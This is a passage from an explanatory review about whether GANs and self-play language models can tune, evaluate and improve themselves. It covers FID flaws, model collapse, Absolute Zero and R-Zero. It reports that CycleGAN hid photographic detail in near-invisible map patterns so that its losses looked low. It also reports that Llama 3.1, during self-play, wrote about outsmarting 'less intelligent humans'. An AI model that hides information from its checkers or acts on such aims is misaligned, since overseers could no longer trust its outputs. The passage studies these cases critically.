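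The table can't show how much each repair contributed, because the model also trained for longer at every stage and the learning rate changed too. The classifier in the last stage had learned from ImageNet's human labels, and the researchers added augmentation at the same stage. They reported the earliest epoch at which each model reached its best FID. Continued manual work produced these scores, and a run left alone after the first stage could have improved only through further training under the same settings.

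Lin and colleagues also tried two remedies with theoretical support, an optimiser designed for two-player games and separate learning rates for the two networks, but neither helped. However, they did not need a new search for each generator depth. When they made a generator two or four times as deep by repeating its layers, they divided its learning rate by the same factor. The deepest version, with 112 layers, reached an FID of 1.94.

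Another limit appears in a variant of the model that produces an image in several steps, each moving it from one noise level to another. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) notes that training becomes increasingly unstable as these steps get smaller, and that the objective breaks down when the step size reaches zero. Researchers who want the image to move continuously between noise levels therefore need a new objective, because tuning hyperparameters can't fix the existing one.

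*TwinFlow* (2025) avoids the contest between separate networks, on the grounds that a GAN loss adds significant complexity. Time in a flow model normally runs from 0 to 1. *TwinFlow* extends it to run from −1 to 1 and uses the two halves to create an adversarial signal within a single network. This removes the discriminator and the need to balance its training with the generator's. But the method is then no longer a GAN in the usual sense, so its success would be little evidence that GANs can tune themselves.

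### Feedback rules inside the training loop

A program can take over some tuning if it has a measurement to track and a rule for adjusting the setting in response. StyleGAN2-ADA, which Karras, Aittala and colleagues introduced in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), adjusts the amount of augmentation this way. Augmentation randomly shifts, rotates or recolours the images that the discriminator sees, which makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise a small data set. Too little augmentation lets the discriminator overfit, and too much can teach the generator to produce altered images.

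The program estimates overfitting from the signs of the discriminator's raw scores on real training images:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\operatorname{sign}(D(x))\right]$$

$r$ is 0 if half the real images get a positive score and half a negative one, and 1 if all of them get a positive score. The usual target is 0.6, which corresponds to 80 percent positive scores. Every few batches throughout the run, the program raises the probability of augmentation if $r$ is above the target and lowers it if $r$ is below.

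This is self-tuning, though in a narrow sense, because the program changes a setting in response to the state of training. People still choose the target, how quickly the setting changes and the list of permitted alterations. That list determines which differences between images the discriminator learns to ignore, which is why Lin and colleagues avoided augmentation in their unguided models. The rule also can't directly detect that the generator has lost variety, because its measure comes only from real images.

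Huang and colleagues removed the adaptive rule. R3GAN instead raises the probability of augmentation along a fixed curve, and they saw no loss of performance, so the rule was not essential to good results on their data. But the fixed curve needs an end point, and they set a different one for most data sets, between 0.3 and 0.55. A person must therefore choose beforehand a number that the program would have found during training.

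Adversarial flow models use a feedback rule for a different problem, the varying size of the gradient that the discriminator passes to the generator. That size depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the penalty strength, so a transport weight that suits one model may be far too large or too small for another. Lin and colleagues' program divides the gradient by a running average of its size. This let them use a single transport weight for several model sizes, though they still had to choose that weight themselves.

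Nowinowski and Krawiec use the generator's running average as a teacher during training, and they tested how much the settings matter. Doubling both the strength of the teaching and the half-life of the average lowered the FID on faces from 3.21 to 2.74. These were the largest values they tried, so better settings may lie outside the range they tested. Every combination beat the original model, which suggests that a user of this generator could get by with poorly chosen settings. The method conflicted with the training schedule of another generator, StyleGAN-XL, which blurs the discriminator's images early in training. They had to delay the teaching and increase it gradually, because the teacher would otherwise have reinforced details that the blur was hiding.

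### Searching for an architecture

Architecture search automates decisions that a feedback rule does not cover. *AutoGAN*, by Gong, Chang and colleagues (2019), uses a controller network to design the generator. For each block, the controller selects components such as the kind of normalisation, the method of enlarging the image and the connections between layers. A program trains the resulting GAN briefly and measures its Inception Score, and the controller learns to propose designs that score higher.

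The best design the search found reached an FID of 12.42 on CIFAR-10, better than the 14.73 that Brock and colleagues got with BigGAN. This comparison favors the search, because nobody had yet retuned BigGAN for that data set, and its FID later fell to 4.16. R3GAN, whose architecture people designed, scored 1.96. These figures show that further human work still helped after a search automated one part of the design in 2019. They don't show that people design GANs better than a search does, because the later models had years of other advances to draw on.

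The search could only combine the options it was given. Gong and colleagues also decided how the discriminator would grow alongside the generator, which score counted as a reward and how long each candidate would train. A short trial favours designs that learn quickly and can miss a late collapse. BigGAN's runs showed that a model can appear to train normally for 200,000 iterations before it collapses.

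### AI agents as tuners

An AI agent here means a language model that can write code, start training runs, read the results and decide what to try next. Unlike the search in *AutoGAN*, which chooses from a fixed set of options, an agent can rewrite the training program, so in principle it could do everything Lin and colleagues did by hand. However, nobody seems to have published a comparison between an agent's tuning of a GAN or other adversarial model and tuning by a human or a simple random search.

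An agent's success in other machine-learning experiments would be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that it could tune a GAN. In most training, the agent can rely on a falling loss on held-out data as a sign of progress. A GAN's losses don't indicate image quality, so the agent would have to repeatedly generate and score images, and distinguish a temporary stall from the start of a collapse.

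Computing time is another obstacle. Training one R3GAN model on ImageNet takes about 5,000 processor-hours, so ten complete attempts would take 50,000. An agent could save time as people do, by abandoning bad runs early or experimenting on small models, but both shortcuts have misled people. Settings that were stable in small GANs failed in BigGAN, and late collapses came with little warning.

Some of the recorded human work looks easy to automate. An ordinary script could test several old discriminators, continue from each for a while and keep the best, once somebody had chosen the score and the budget. Choosing $\gamma$ for a new data set is a search over a single number, and it is slow only because each run is long.

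Other repairs required somebody to rethink the problem. Lin and colleagues found a substitute for R1 because their software couldn't compute the original. Li and colleagues fixed a late decline by redrawing their critic's random mixing of features, which nobody had treated as a setting. No search over the listed hyperparameters would have found either repair, but an agent that can edit code might. A fair test would give the agent a failing adversarial run without naming the cause, then compare its repair with those of experienced researchers who had the same computing budget.

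## Who judges the output and decides when to stop?

Even a training run that needs no repair has to stop at some point, and choosing when requires knowing whether the images are still improving. A GAN's losses don't show this, so the information has to come from a separate automatic measure or from people who look at the images.

### Why the losses don't track quality

The generator's loss depends on both its images and the discriminator scoring them. With the loss $-\log D(G(z))$, fakes that score 0.1 give a loss of 2.30. Training improves them until the same discriminator scores them 0.3, and the loss falls to 1.20. Then the discriminator learns to detect their remaining faults, the score drops back to 0.1, and the loss returns to 2.30 even though the images are better than before. Similarly, a falling loss can mean better images or a worse discriminator.

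Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, trained GANs on photographs of bedrooms and plotted $\tfrac12V+\log 2$ during training. By the 2014 theorem, this quantity equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence if the discriminator is perfect, and is a lower bound on it otherwise. With a DCGAN generator, the images improved while the curve stayed level or rose, often close to its maximum of log 2. With simpler networks for both the generator and the discriminator, the curve went up and down regardless of how the images looked. A program that monitored only these curves would have had no basis for deciding whether to stop or continue.

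### The Wasserstein GAN's learning curve

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a loss that behaves like a distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the generated examples would have to move to become the real ones. With real data at 0, it is 0.001 for fakes at 0.001 and 1,000 for fakes at 1,000, two cases that the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't tell apart. Nobody can compute this distance directly for a whole distribution of photographs, but it equals

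$$W=\max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[f(G(z))]$$

The condition under the maximum limits the steepness of $f$ by requiring that its values for two images differ by no more than the distance between the images. A network called the critic replaces the discriminator and approximates $f$. To limit the critic's steepness, the program clips each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. It also updates the critic five times for every generator update, so that the gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated images estimates the distance between their distributions reasonably well.

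In experiments with two kinds of generator, this estimate fell as the generated images of bedrooms improved. In a third run, with learning rates that were far too high, the images didn't improve and the estimate stayed flat. Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that researchers no longer needed to stare at samples to find out whether training had failed.

"Wasserstein GAN" does not present its loss as a way of evaluating models, for two reasons. First, clipping the critic's weights limits its steepness only to some unknown constant, which depends on the critic's architecture. A critic allowed to be twice as steep gives twice the distance for the same images, so numbers from different critics aren't comparable. Second, no one can tell how close a critic of finite size comes to the true distance.

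Later experiments were less favourable. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested WGAN-GP, the version with a gradient penalty instead of clipping. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 small colour photographs, for which a program can calculate the exact distance (41.21), and trained a critic on them for 300,000 updates. Even after they corrected for the critic's steepness, its estimate was about ten times too small at every setting they tried. The critic's task is harder in normal training, because it gets at most ten updates before the generator changes again. When they trained WGAN-GP on celebrity faces, the faces improved but the loss didn't fall. Stanczuk and colleagues explain that the loss reflects how the generator performs against the current critic, a defect it shares with the ordinary GAN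 loss.

A better estimate didn't help either. Another variant of the method closely matched the exact distance between batches of real and generated faces, but its faces were blurry. The distance compares images pixel by pixel, and a blurred average is fairly close to many different photographs. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a generator producing actual photographs would get a worse batch distance than one producing a set of such averages. Batches are also far too small to estimate the true distance. For simple bell-curve data in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) had already argued that a critic can rarely be trained to convergence, and that it would overfit the training set if it were.

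Most of this evidence concerns the gradient-penalty version, so it doesn't refute the original curves. But it does mean that a Wasserstein loss can track image quality in one set-up and not in another, and somebody has to look at the images to check. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) still lists the correlation between lower loss and better images as an advantage, although it adds that an accurate estimate needs impractically large batches.

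### What FID can and can't decide

FID works well for the narrow task of deciding when to stop a run. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) call it highly dependable for monitoring convergence and say that large values indicate failed training quite reliably. Lower scores in a hyperparameter search also generally seem to mean better images. Part of their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. This supports the kind of automatic early stopping that Lucic and colleagues simulated.

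Using FID to compare different designs is riskier. The classifier behind FID learned to recognise ImageNet's categories, which include neither "person" nor "face". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a generated portrait affect the score most, and found that they were usually outside the face, in places where the classifier detected a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

To see how much such details matter, the researchers generated 250,000 images with an unchanged generator and drew 50,000 of them using weights that a program had optimised to lower the FID. The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for pictures of places. The images with the largest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the smallest, although a real improvement of that size would be obvious to anyone. When the researchers repeated the measurement with features from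 CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the score for faces improved by only 4.3 percent.

A GAN can exploit the same weakness without anyone intending it. Some engineers build the discriminator on top of a network already trained to classify ImageNet images, which speeds up training and lowers FID. One such model, Projected FastGAN, got about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2 but produced far more distorted faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sauer and colleagues in which people also preferred StyleGAN2, and the CLIP-based score ranked it higher too. They attribute the mismatch to the discriminator's feedback, which carries information about ImageNet's categories, so the generator learns to reproduce the features that FID measures. The classifier-guided final stage of the adversarial flow model may have benefited in a similar way, although that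 model was generating pictures of those categories.

Lucic and colleagues pointed out that FID also rewards a model for memorising its training images, because generated images are usually compared with the training set. Comparing them with held-out photographs doesn't solve the problem, because copied training images would then score as well as real training photographs do, far better than any generator Lucic and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

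Measures designed to detect memorisation don't fill this gap. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested several in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, and none could distinguish memorisation from other faults, such as underfitting or a loss of variety. They did find that models trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced training images, though models trained on larger collections such as ImageNet did not necessarily do so.

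### Asking people

People can judge whether a picture looks real, but the result depends on how they are asked. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test. Each evaluator sees 50 real and 50 generated images in random order, knows that half are fake, and has no time limit. The score is the percentage of wrong answers, so 50 percent means that people do no better than guessing. Evaluators must first pass a qualifying test by correctly classifying at least 65 percent of both the real and the fake images, and they earn a bonus for each right answer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 930 evaluators through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, 30 for each test. A test takes each evaluator ten minutes and costs about $60 in all.

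These are the results for celebrity faces at 64 by 64 pixels:

| Generator | Wrong answers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, with restricted noise | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 43.6 |

Of the four generators, StyleGAN fooled people most often but had the worst FID, 131.7. Over all six models of faces that Zhou and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.029, where perfect agreement would be −1. Six models are too few to settle much, and StyleGAN's FID looks odd, because another distance based on the same classifier ranked it second of the four. Part of the disagreement is also legitimate, because FID penalises the loss of variety that comes from restricting the noise, which a person judging one image at a time can hardly notice. On larger faces, the restriction raised StyleGAN's share of wrong answers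 from 19.0 to 27.6 percent and worsened its FID from 4.4 to 13.8.

Stein and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 41 models, four data sets, more than 1,000 paid participants and 207,000 answers. No existing measure agreed strongly with people. Participants mistook images from diffusion models for real ones more often than images from GANs on three of the data sets, and about equally often on faces. Yet GANs frequently had the better FID, so comparing the two families by FID tends to favor GANs. The researchers checked whether people were overlooking a lack of variety in the diffusion models' images and found that they were not. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when they replaced the classifier with DINOv2, a network that learned its features from images without labels.

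So a program can take over much of the judging, but only after people have established that its scores are meaningful. A score they have approved can also become unreliable later. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) includes a variant of its image generator trained using DINOv2's features. A DINOv2-based score for such a generator could be inflated by the same leak that made Projected FastGAN look good.

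Human judges could in principle decide when to stop. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN at three points in training, and the share of judges' wrong answers rose from 29.5 percent after 4,000 epochs to 45.9 percent after 9,000 and 50.3 percent after 25,000. The last 16,000 epochs added less than five points, and whether that was worth the computing time depends on the budget and purpose. Frequent checks would be expensive. In a run of 200,000 iterations, one test every 1,000 iterations would cost $12,000 and take 6,000 evaluator sessions. In practice, people judge a few finished models, and a program picks the checkpoints using a cheaper measure. Stein and colleagues, for example, showed people images from each model's checkpoint with the lowest FID.

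Researchers in 2025 and 2026 judged image generators in different ways. Huang and colleagues, Nowinowski and Krawiec, and *Adversarial Flow Models* all compared them by FID, while Lin, Xia and colleagues asked human raters about their one-step models. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* scores alignment with the prompt, rendering of text, diversity, style and reasoning separately, then averages the scores. Its own model, which needs two passes through the network per image, averages 53.06. Z-Image-Turbo, which uses eight passes, averages 52.84, although it does better on text, diversity and reasoning. Someone has to decide how much each score counts, and that decision can change the ranking. If diversity counted three times as much as each of the other scores, Z-Image-Turbo would score higher.

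### A map with a hidden photograph

All of these measures test whether the output looks like real data. Sometimes that is the wrong test, and a training run can then go smoothly and satisfy every term in its loss without doing what its designers wanted.

CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without needing a matching map for each photograph. One generator, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. A further term in the loss penalises the difference between a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction:

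$$\|G(F(x))-x\|$$

A matching term applies to maps. The designers reasoned that $G$ can restore the photograph only if the map preserves its content, so a small difference should mean a faithful map.

But a street map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to restore the photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that $F$ learned to store the missing details in the map as a faint pattern of pixel variations, nearly invisible to people, which $G$ learned to read. The maps looked real and the reconstructions were nearly perfect, so both parts of the loss were low.

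The researchers noticed the problem when a white roof with black dots in one photograph appeared as plain grey in the generated map, yet the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction. When they increased the map's local contrast, areas that had looked empty turned out to be full of variation.

The training losses could not have revealed this, since the hidden pattern is what made them low, but a simple automatic test would have. Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps before reconstructing the photographs. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Neither would have mattered much if the visible map had carried the information. A program can run this test on every checkpoint, but nobody had a reason to write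 that program until someone wondered about the dots.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

The same kind of model can do more serious damage in medicine, where researchers have proposed using it to convert one type of scan into another for doctors to read. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, converted brain scans between two types of magnetic resonance image, FLAIR and T1. The discriminator learns from a training set what T1 scans look like. If that set contains only healthy brains, a tumour is a sign that a scan is fake, so the generator scores better by leaving it out, and if every brain in the set has a tumour, it scores better by adding one.

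To test this, they set the share of T1 training scans with tumours at eleven levels from 0 to 100 percent. At each level they trained a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN that learns from matched pairs of scans, and a network with no discriminator that minimises the pixel error. They translated 300 new scans with all 33 models and used a classifier to detect tumours in the results. With CycleGAN, the share of scans in which the classifier found a tumour rose with the share in the training set, whether or not the patient had one. The conditional GAN's results varied less, but its pixel errors also changed with the training set. The network without a discriminator was the most consistent, and failed badly only when its training set contained no tumours.

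Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, and few hospitals would train on a set of scans in which all or none show a tumour. But it is easy to create a milder imbalance by accident, for instance by collecting one type of scan from a screening programme and the other from a cancer ward.

CycleGAN's reconstruction term offers little protection, because the generator can remove a tumour from the visible scan and keep the information in a faint pattern, as it did with the dots on the roof. FID wouldn't help either, because removing a tumour would improve the score against a set of healthy scans, if it changed the score at all.

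Cohen and colleagues could measure the damage because their synthetic data set contains the true T1 scan for every FLAIR scan. A program that compares the translation with the true scan will catch a missing tumour. But CycleGAN is appealing because it works without such pairs, and a hospital that already had the true scan wouldn't need the translation.

A program could instead look for tumours in both the original and the translation and raise an alarm if the answers differ. The classifier in this study was right 80 percent of the time. If two such classifiers, one for each type of scan, made independent errors, they would disagree about 32 percent of faithful translations, and a doctor would have to review all of those. The check would also cover only tumours. Cohen and colleagues point out that a translation can just as easily alter a feature that nobody has labelled, such as the signs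 of a disease missing from the training data. They advise against using translated scans for diagnosis until there are proper tools to verify them.

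## Can improvement continue beyond the human data?

The standard GAN game doesn't reward open-ended improvement, which would be the strongest sense in which a GAN could train itself. GANs trained on their own images get worse. Language models that generate their own problems have come closer to open-ended improvement, mainly where a program checks the answers.

### The imitation ceiling

According to the 2014 theorem, the generator's loss is lowest when its images match the training data. The data therefore limit how good the images can get, because the discriminator penalises any difference from them, even an improvement. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 in a collection is beautifully composed, but one in ten of the generator's pictures is. The best discriminator gives each of those beautiful pictures a probability of being real of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 0.01. Training then pushes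 the generator back towards making such pictures only one time in 1,000.

The ceiling applies to the whole collection of generated images, not to each one. A generator that matches its data perfectly can still draw faces of people who don't exist, and a user who restricts the noise can get better pictures than average by giving up variety. Surprises are also possible under the ceiling. Nobody labelled the glasses for the network in LeCun's example, and CycleGAN hid photographs in its maps without anyone planning it. But those networks were still learning to produce output that resembled their training data, so surprising results aren't evidence that quality will keep rising.

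Designers can give a generator an additional goal. AICAN, an art generator from 2017, was designed to learn artistic styles and then deviate from them. This goal takes it beyond pure imitation, but only because people decided that deviation was desirable.

### Training on generated images

AICAN's pictures have since become training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) shows examples of them in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, alongside pictures from StyleGAN and other generators. If generated images were as good as real ones for training, a GAN could supply its own data indefinitely. But the usual worry is model collapse, in which models degrade over generations as each one learns from the output of earlier ones.

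Alemohammad and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2. They trained a model on 70,000 real photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and used it to generate 70,000 new faces. They trained a second model from scratch on those faces alone, a third on the second model's faces, and so on. The damage was clear within five generations. The FID rose with each generation, while precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, and recall, a measure of how much of the real variety they cover, both fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces also grew more prominent, because each new model learned it as if it were a feature of real faces.

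They then restricted the noise when generating each new training set, as people often do to get better-looking images. Precision now rose, but recall fell faster than before and the FID still got worse. In a similar experiment with a diffusion model, handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation without such a restriction. The restriction kept them legible, but the model ended up drawing essentially one version of each digit.

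The loss of variety doesn't require a flawed network. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to a finite sample drawn from the previous generation's curve. The estimated variance is

$$s_t^2=s_{t-1}^2\,y_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y_t]=1$$

where $y_t$ is a random factor that reflects the luck of the sample. The factor averages 1, but repeated multiplication still shrinks the variance, since a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves only 99 percent. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls to about 36 percent of its original value after 100 generations. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches zero with probability 1. Larger samples only slow this down. Drawing samples closer to the average speeds it up: if each generation samples with 70 percent of the estimated variance, less than a quarter is left after four rounds.

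In a second set-up, every StyleGAN2 model trained on the original 70,000 photographs and the faces generated by all the earlier models. Quality and variety still declined, though more slowly. The share of real photographs shrank with each generation. By the sixth, the training set included 350,000 generated faces, so only one image in six was real.

In the third set-up, which added fresh real data in every generation, the decline could stop. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this on bell curves and on the digit model, but not on a GAN. In one run, each digit model learned from 2,000 new real images and 2,000 generated ones, and the FID settled at a level that didn't depend on how much real data the first model had received. With the bell curves, a modest amount of generated data helped, because it carried over information from real data that earlier models had seen. Too much did harm when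 sampling was restricted. Fresh real data can therefore prevent the decline, but the standard still comes from people or the world outside the model.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier experiments threw away old data in each generation. On the web, new material is mostly added to the old. They tested both cases on small language models trained on children's stories, a diffusion model of molecules, and variational autoencoders (which compress and reconstruct images) trained on celebrity faces. All of these models got worse when generated data replaced the old data. When it accumulated alongside the original data, the language models' error stayed level or fell, and the molecule model's stayed roughly constant.

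The result for faces was weaker. Error still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't test a GAN. Their "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the language experiment shows what happens when a small model keeps its original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

They explain the difference with linear regression, where each generation fits a line (or its equivalent in $d$ dimensions) to $T$ examples whose labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The next generation gets its labels from the fitted model, with new noise added. After $n$ generations, the expected error is

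$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

With replacement, every generation adds as much error as the first. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum can never exceed $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64. In a third case, each generation trains only on generated data, but on a larger set each time. The error then grows roughly as the sum of $1/i$, which is slow but has no limit. This table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

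| Generation | Replace | Generated data only, growing set | Accumulate with the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column shows why the two teams can disagree about collapse while largely agreeing on the facts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit. Alemohammad and colleagues say that a sequence of models "goes MAD" (Model Autophagy Disorder) if its distance from the real data keeps growing. The model in the last column meets both conditions. The StyleGAN2 models that Alemohammad's team trained also accumulated data, and they got worse over six generations, which is compatible with an eventual limit. Neither result supports runaway improvement. In the linear model, even the best way of reusing generated data leaves every later generation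 worse than the first.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that earlier remedies only made quality level off, no higher than the first model's. It presents a training method that it claims prevents the decline completely without outside knowledge. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) instead corrects the generated data before reuse. The corrections can add information the model didn't have, but a person has to make them or write expert knowledge into a program that does.

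By 2026, researchers agreed about training only on generated data but still disagreed about mixing it with real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that collapse is inevitable if generated data fully replace real data, but that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which as little as 0.1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and a reply that many catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic set-ups. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept, and how the size of the training set changes.

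Part of the difficulty is still how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. By that test, a model could improve in every generation and still have collapsed. There is less evidence about commercial models. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative economy, calls the evidence of decline in recent releases mixed and notes that most companies haven't disclosed how much generated material they filter out. The standard advice, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is still to keep real human data in the training set.

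### Absolute Zero, where a program checks the answers

A system can do more than imitate people if its training measures success by something other than human examples. In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so the program AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself and be rewarded for winning moves even if no human had ever played them. A discriminator trained on human games would have marked such moves as fake.

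Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied this idea to language models, with the programming language Python in place of the rules. They count GANs as an earlier form of self-play, and the two are similar in that one role produces material that challenges another. *Absolute Zero* differs in using Python, which neither role can change, to check whether an answer is right.

One language model plays both roles, proposer and solver. Training repeats these steps:

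1. The program shows the model some of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one, usually a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the proposed program and records the output. It discards programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The solver sees part of the result and has to supply the rest. It predicts the output from the program and the input, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples.
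4. Python checks the answer by running the code. In the last kind of task, it also tests the solver's program on examples the solver hasn't seen.
5. The training program rewards both roles and updates the model.

A correct answer earns the solver 1. A wrong one costs it 0.5, and a badly formatted one costs it 1. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds at a task, the proposer earns

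$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 when one attempt succeeds, 0.125 when seven succeed, and zero when all or none succeed. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver can still occasionally do, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

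Training began with only one supplied example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six maths tests. The two final scores average 50.4, which is 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems, though that model scored higher in maths, at 41.6. Some of the tests are small. One has 30 problems, and four more correct answers on it account for about 2 of the 15 points gained in maths.

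The contest between the two roles contributed only a small part of the gain from self-play, and most of it came from practising on tasks that Python could check. The general version of the same model started at 39.8 and reached 46.8 with the full method. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and not the proposer's skill at setting tasks, it reached 45.4.

Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points for three billion parameters and 13.2 for fourteen billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger ones kept improving beyond 200 training steps and were still improving when the experiment ended. This is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show that the improvement would continue forever.

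### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, and noticed that it occasionally wrote worrying things while reasoning about a task. In one case it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment". They acknowledged that they hadn't addressed how to manage a self-improving system safely, and concluded that such training still needs oversight even if nobody has to write the tasks.

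The sentence is weak evidence that self-play gave the model an ambition. Llama had already learned from a huge amount of text, which would have included stories about scheming machines, and writing a sentence like this isn't the same as acting on it. Testing whether the training was responsible would require comparing how often the model writes such passages before and after it. Still, the episode exposes a gap in the method. The rewards depend only on the answer and its format, so the model can write anything in its reasoning without losing reward if the answer is right.

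### R-Zero, where a vote replaces the checker

Python can't check the answers to most questions people ask in ordinary language. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a checker. They started with two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them.

In each round, they first train the Challenger while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers every new problem ten times, and the program takes the most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward before penalties is

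$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

The Challenger receives a reward of 1 for a problem on which five of the ten answers agree, and 0.2 for one on which nine agree. A penalty for similar problems discourages repetition. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. The Solver trains on these problems and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority answer.

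This can work for a while because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the Solver picks the right one 60 percent of the time. The majority of 11 independent attempts is then right about 75 percent of the time, so the Solver trains on answers that are more accurate than its own single attempts. But if the Solver is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and training makes the mistake more frequent. The Challenger's reward shifts the problems toward this second case because it is higher when the Solver is uncertain.

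A four-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 according to the paper's summary, or to 49.9 according to its main table, before falling. The next table shows the maths score after each round of 15 Solver updates, and the share of majority answers that another company's model judged correct. The last two columns are for a version in which a single model played both roles.

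| Solver updates | Two models: maths score | Two models: correct majority answers | One model: maths score | One model: correct majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

Models of every size eventually got worse in this test, but the larger ones did so later. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed best after the first round. The four-billion-parameter model lost part of its gain but was still better after the fourth round than before training.

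Huang, Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers can't be the only explanation for the decline. The smallest model began to decline when about 71 percent of its majority answers were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49 percent. The researchers suggest that a form of model collapse may also contribute, in which the model loses variety and amplifies its own biases. If so, the loop has the same weakness as a GAN trained on faces it generated.

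R-Zero worked best as preparation for training on human data. A model trained first with R-Zero and then on labelled maths problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone.

### Successors in 2026

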